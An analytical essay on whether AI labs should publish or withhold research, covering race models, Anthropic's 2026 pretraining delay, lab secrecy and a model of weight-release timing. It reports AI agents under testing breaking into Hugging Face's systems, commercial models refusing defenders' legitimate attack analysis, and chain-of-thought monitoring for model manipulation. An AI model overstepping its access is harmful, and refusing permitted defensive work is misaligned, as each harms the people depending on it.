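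A large lead is not always safer, either. In an earlier model from Stafford and colleagues' *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2021), as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals but raises it between very hostile ones. This makes Bostrom's argument harder to apply to countries that regard each other as enemies, because helping the weaker one catch up might reduce the danger.

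A leader can also share selectively. *The IAEA Solution* presents a game model of a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. A leader that has already published everything has less to offer in such a bargain.

### Who has reason to share

The philosopher Michael Strevens studied when competing scientists would agree to share what they know. In his 2017 model, sharing makes each research group more likely to reach a discovery eventually. It doesn't change any group's chance of being first if, for example, it saves every group the same amount of time or shortens every group's work by the same factor. Self-interested groups then have good reason to share.

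Suppose one group needs 12 months and another needs 18. If sharing saves each of them three months, they finish in 9 and 15 months, and the lead is still six months. If sharing instead cuts both times by a third, they finish in 8 and 12 months, and the lead falls to four months. Strevens's result therefore doesn't resolve Bostrom's concern, because a leader can stay ahead and still lose the time it needed for control work.

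The result also fails when sharing helps one group more than another. A new training method most helps the developers who lacked it. Safety research seems less likely to change who wins, so rivals have more reason to share it while keeping capabilities research to themselves. This is close to the division Bostrom wanted.

In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) asked when a developer in a race would choose to open its models. In their model, each developer cares about its position relative to its best competitor. Opening a model brings the developer outside improvements and a better reputation, which helps with recruitment, but gives competitors something to build on. A developer opens its model if its own gain exceeds the rise in its best competitor's position.

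Developers far behind have the most reason to open their models, because their work adds little to what the leaders already have. Suppose the leader has 100 points and a trailing developer has 70. If the trailing developer opens its model, gains 4 points and gives the leader 1, the gap between them falls from 30 points to 27.

The leader may also want to publish. Suppose that publishing would give the leader 4 points, the second developer 2 and the third 20, making the positions 104, 92 and 90. The leader benefits because its margin over its closest competitor grows from 10 points to 12. But the third developer, which was 30 points behind the leader, is now only 14 behind. A decision that makes sense for the leader can thus bring another developer close to the frontier, and Bostrom fears having many developers there.

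Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress and leave disasters out. The best outcome by their measure could therefore be dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Mladenovic and colleagues also do not measure how much real developers gain by opening, so their results do not show which companies should open.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic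 also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". So his company slowed part of its work despite being in a close race, without waiting for its rivals. That counts against the strongest version of Bostrom's claim, that a tight race could make pausing impossible. But it is consistent with Bostrom's arithmetic, since a company with a lead of a few months could delay six weeks and stay ahead.

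The delay also slowed progress less than it might seem, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate the effect. The group estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to that throughout the period of rapid automation, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

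If the estimate is roughly right, the delay is weak evidence about the kind of pause Bostrom had in mind, in which a developer that already has a finished system gives up months of progress. No one can yet tell whether rivals gained from the delay, since pretraining is not due to start until January.

OpenAI also paused its model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach that summer had forced the pause.

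People inside the companies still describe the pressure much as Bostrom did. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by company employees, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic had argued in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. None of this shows how much publication contributes to the pressure, since companies with similar computing budgets might be closely matched even if they published nothing.

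How much a longer lead helps depends on how long the control work would take. Amodei believes AI can be built safely without stopping development. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, neither a four-month nor a nine-month lead would give a developer enough time, and keeping research secret could not lengthen the lead enough.

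## Whom secrecy delays, and for how long

Since 2023 the leading AI laboratories have kept more of their research secret. They have given their reasons, but it is harder to establish how long the secrecy delays others.

### What the laboratories withheld

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method as well as its weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers exam results and safety findings at length but omits the model's size, hardware, computing budget, dataset and training method. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

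The report did not rank the two reasons, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did within a day of the launch. Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became capable of more harm.

The competitive harm of publishing falls on OpenAI, since many companies wanted to build the same thing. The safety harm would fall on the public, but secrecy about methods did little to prevent it in 2023, because a fraudster could subscribe to GPT-4 and only an organisation able to train a very large model could have used the missing details. Closer competition might also endanger the public by making developers less careful, and OpenAI warned in its report's system card that a race could lower safety standards.

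Some critics suspected that OpenAI also kept its training data secret because it feared copyright lawsuits. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Users see a summary of this "chain of thought", but OpenAI hides the original. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model. OpenAI hoped that staff could check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its users. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not train it to keep its reasoning presentable, and therefore did not want the public to see that reasoning.

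Here the stated harms fall on both the firm and the public. The monitoring argument is serious, but it better explains why OpenAI left the reasoning unpolished than why qualified outsiders could not read it. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other developers from training on the reasoning. As someone who builds software on such models, he was unhappy with the decision to hide it.

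Google DeepMind's reasons seem to have been mostly commercial. In spring 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made publishing harder in order to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which draws on the same Financial Times report. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

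A six-month embargo on a new training method protects the firm from an ordinary competitiveness hazard. But the scientists also said that DeepMind had blocked comparisons in which its Gemini models did badly. Such a paper would help a rival by informing customers, without teaching the rival anything, so it doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of a competitiveness hazard. Publishing it would harm only the firm, and customers are worse off without it. DeepMind also reportedly blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. There could be a security reason for telling the other company first, but the scientists didn't give that as the reason.

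### Whose interests secrecy serves

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), written while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, the law professor Crootof warned that an organisation might overstate a danger to justify keeping research secret for its own benefit. Even when the danger is real, withholding research favours large institutions over small ones, because the large ones can still learn from their own unpublished work.

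The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a related loophole. If a paper reveals a risk in a model, people with a stake in the model could suppress the paper and call this a responsible release strategy. The institute wanted publishers to keep a public list of the papers they reject and their reasons for rejecting them.

Crootof proposed that developers explain what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This worked fairly well with GPT-4. OpenAI stated its reasons, a journalist asked about them, and the public learned that competition was the main one. It works less well when outsiders don't know that a paper exists, as with the research DeepMind reportedly blocked.

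A commercial motive doesn't show that withholding is wrong, and companies can have commercial motives for openness too. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that secrecy helps a company selling access to its model keep its revenue and its hold over users, whether or not it makes anybody safer. Such a company may withhold more than is good for society. But a company may also give away a model to undercut a competitor's product or set a technical standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

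The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom cites in defence of openness, thought that secrecy eventually weakens even those it is supposed to protect. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises his 1989 essay. People on a secret project cannot call on outside experts to settle a technical dispute, so they tend to settle it by office politics. Waste and corruption also become easier to hide because nobody outside can see the decisions. A secret project may still succeed for a while, because people recruited from an open society bring good habits, and in an emergency they have strong reasons to behave well. On this account, the Manhattan Project could succeed in secret, but an organisation that stayed secret for decades would decay.

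Kantrowitz gave few examples. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without obviously failing, and a reader of the summary objected that bodies such as the US National Security Agency have worked in secret for decades without a clear decline. AI companies have also kept improving their models since becoming more secretive. Customers soon find out whether a model is useful, but they cannot as easily tell whether its developer made sound decisions about safety, so Kantrowitz's argument seems stronger for safety work than for capabilities research.

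Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing scrutiny, but they too may learn trade secrets. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the companies feared evaluators working inside them might take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Only a month earlier, both companies had said that evaluators should be free to publish their main findings.

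Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve a newcomer's reports until that evaluator is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting sign-off on entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and an evaluator is free to tell readers if OpenAI has cut a lot.

Redaction protects the firm, and it need not harm the public if it removes only details that don't affect the safety findings. Readers can't check whether a cut meets that condition, so the evaluator's freedom to object is important.

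### How long the lead lasts

Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in tests during the first nine months of 2025. The apparent narrowing is uncertain because the institute's longer tests covered only a handful of simulated networks.

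Chinese releases challenge the case for withholding, because an American company that keeps its work secret does not prevent a Chinese company from publishing. American controls on chip exports may slow the training of future models. But as Commey notes, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained, and China cannot recall those weights once people abroad have copies.

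o1 offers a test of this sort. OpenAI announced it on 12 September 2024 with its reasoning hidden. In January 2025, about four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, along with six smaller models. Hiding the reasoning clearly did not keep such models out of public hands for long.

The dates don't show how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had published the reasoning, or how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's announcement. The announcement was an idea hazard because in it OpenAI told every competitor that performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more time to think.

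*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* reports that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of building R1 by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but a rival can still train on its answers.

Rivals can also discover a method independently, hire people who know it, or steal the weights. Withholding a paper delays those who would have learned from it, but it doesn't prevent theft, and rivals can still distill a model as long as the company sells access to it.

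Commey gives a simple way to combine these routes. Each has a yearly rate, and the average wait in years is 1 divided by the sum of the rates. In an invented example, a paper would add 0.5 to everyone's total. A well-funded rival whose other routes total 1.0 would wait 8 months on average with the paper and 12 months without it. A small group whose other routes total 0.1 would wait 20 months with the paper and 10 years without it. Withholding the paper could therefore delay the rival by four months and the small group by more than eight years.

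The lag between open and closed models does not measure the effect of secrecy. If the American laboratories had published everything, a six-month lag might have been three months, or it might have stayed at six if their rivals were short of chips rather than ideas. To isolate the effect of publishing, researchers would need to compare how long rivals took to adopt published findings and similar findings that companies had withheld. DeepMind's embargoed papers might allow such a comparison if the company disclosed what it had held back and when.

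A lag is also a poor guide to when a particular person can use a model. The Chinese company Moonshot opened online access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running them on at least 64 specialised processors. A government could easily meet that requirement, but a small hospital probably could not.

The AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run in a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts might prefer the cheaper model even if it is months behind.

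### Commey's model

Commey considers a laboratory deciding whether to release the weights of a model useful for both attack and defence. If it withholds them, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. So do defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is 1 − exp(−*λt*), where *λ* is the group's yearly rate of finding one.

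Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get, have a rate close to zero because they have no other way to get one.

In the simplest version, release gives everyone the capability at once. It therefore raises each group's chance of having the capability at time *t* by exp(−*λt*). Commey's rates give these results:

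| Group | Chance after one year if the laboratory withholds | Gain from release after three months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 79 points | 39 points | 15 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 84 points | 50 points | 25 points |
| Opportunists | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points | Nearly 100 points | Nearly 100 points |

At every date, release raises defenders' chance of access more than sophisticated adversaries'. The same is true if we count the whole time each group has access and discount later years. A group that must find its own substitute then gets *λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of the value of immediate access, where *ρ* is the discount rate. With Commey's *ρ* of 0.35, adversaries get 73% and defenders 67%. Withholding gives adversaries the advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

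An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can hold up defenders. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models refused to process the real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. The incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen, and Commey cautions that releasing more weights would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

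Release can still be the worse policy, because the opportunists gain most from it. If there are many of them or they do serious damage, their gain may outweigh the benefit to defenders. A laboratory also cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to them. In that case, after a year, release adds slightly more useful capability for adversaries (0.68 units) than for defenders (0.61 units).

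Adversaries may not be faster than defenders. If their rate were 0.2 and the defenders' 1.5, release would add 82 percentage points to the adversaries' chance after one year and only 22 to the defenders'. Nobody has measured either rate. Commey warns against inferring these rates from the published lags, which show when an open model matches a closed one, not when a given attacker or defender can use it.

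When Commey adds misuse, irreversible harm and the other benefits of access, the best policy at the illustrative rates is to give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, ahead of keeping the model closed. But the order depends heavily on the assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 18% of the 2,048 combinations Commey tried, and in 32% when the assumptions covered a wider range. These percentages reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

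Giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview, helps only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. Commey assumes that selected defenders need about five months on average to finish their repairs, so a typical defender has a 70% chance of finishing in time with a one-year head start and a 42% chance with a three-month one. If adversaries needed only three months on average to find a substitute, even a one-year head start would give a typical defender a 38% chance.

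If an adversary already has an equivalent model, withholding the model deprives defenders but not that adversary. Withholding can then be justified only if it prevents enough misuse by other people, or enough irreversible harm, to outweigh the defenders' loss.

Commey's model concerns weights, and a research paper would benefit the groups differently. Readers of a paper on training methods still need the skill and computing power to train a model. If such a paper raised the adversaries' rate from 0.95 to 1.45 and left the other groups' rates unchanged, the adversaries' chance of having the capability after one year would rise from 61% to 77%. Defenders and opportunists would gain nothing directly, but they would gain later if another developer used the paper to train a model and then released the weights.
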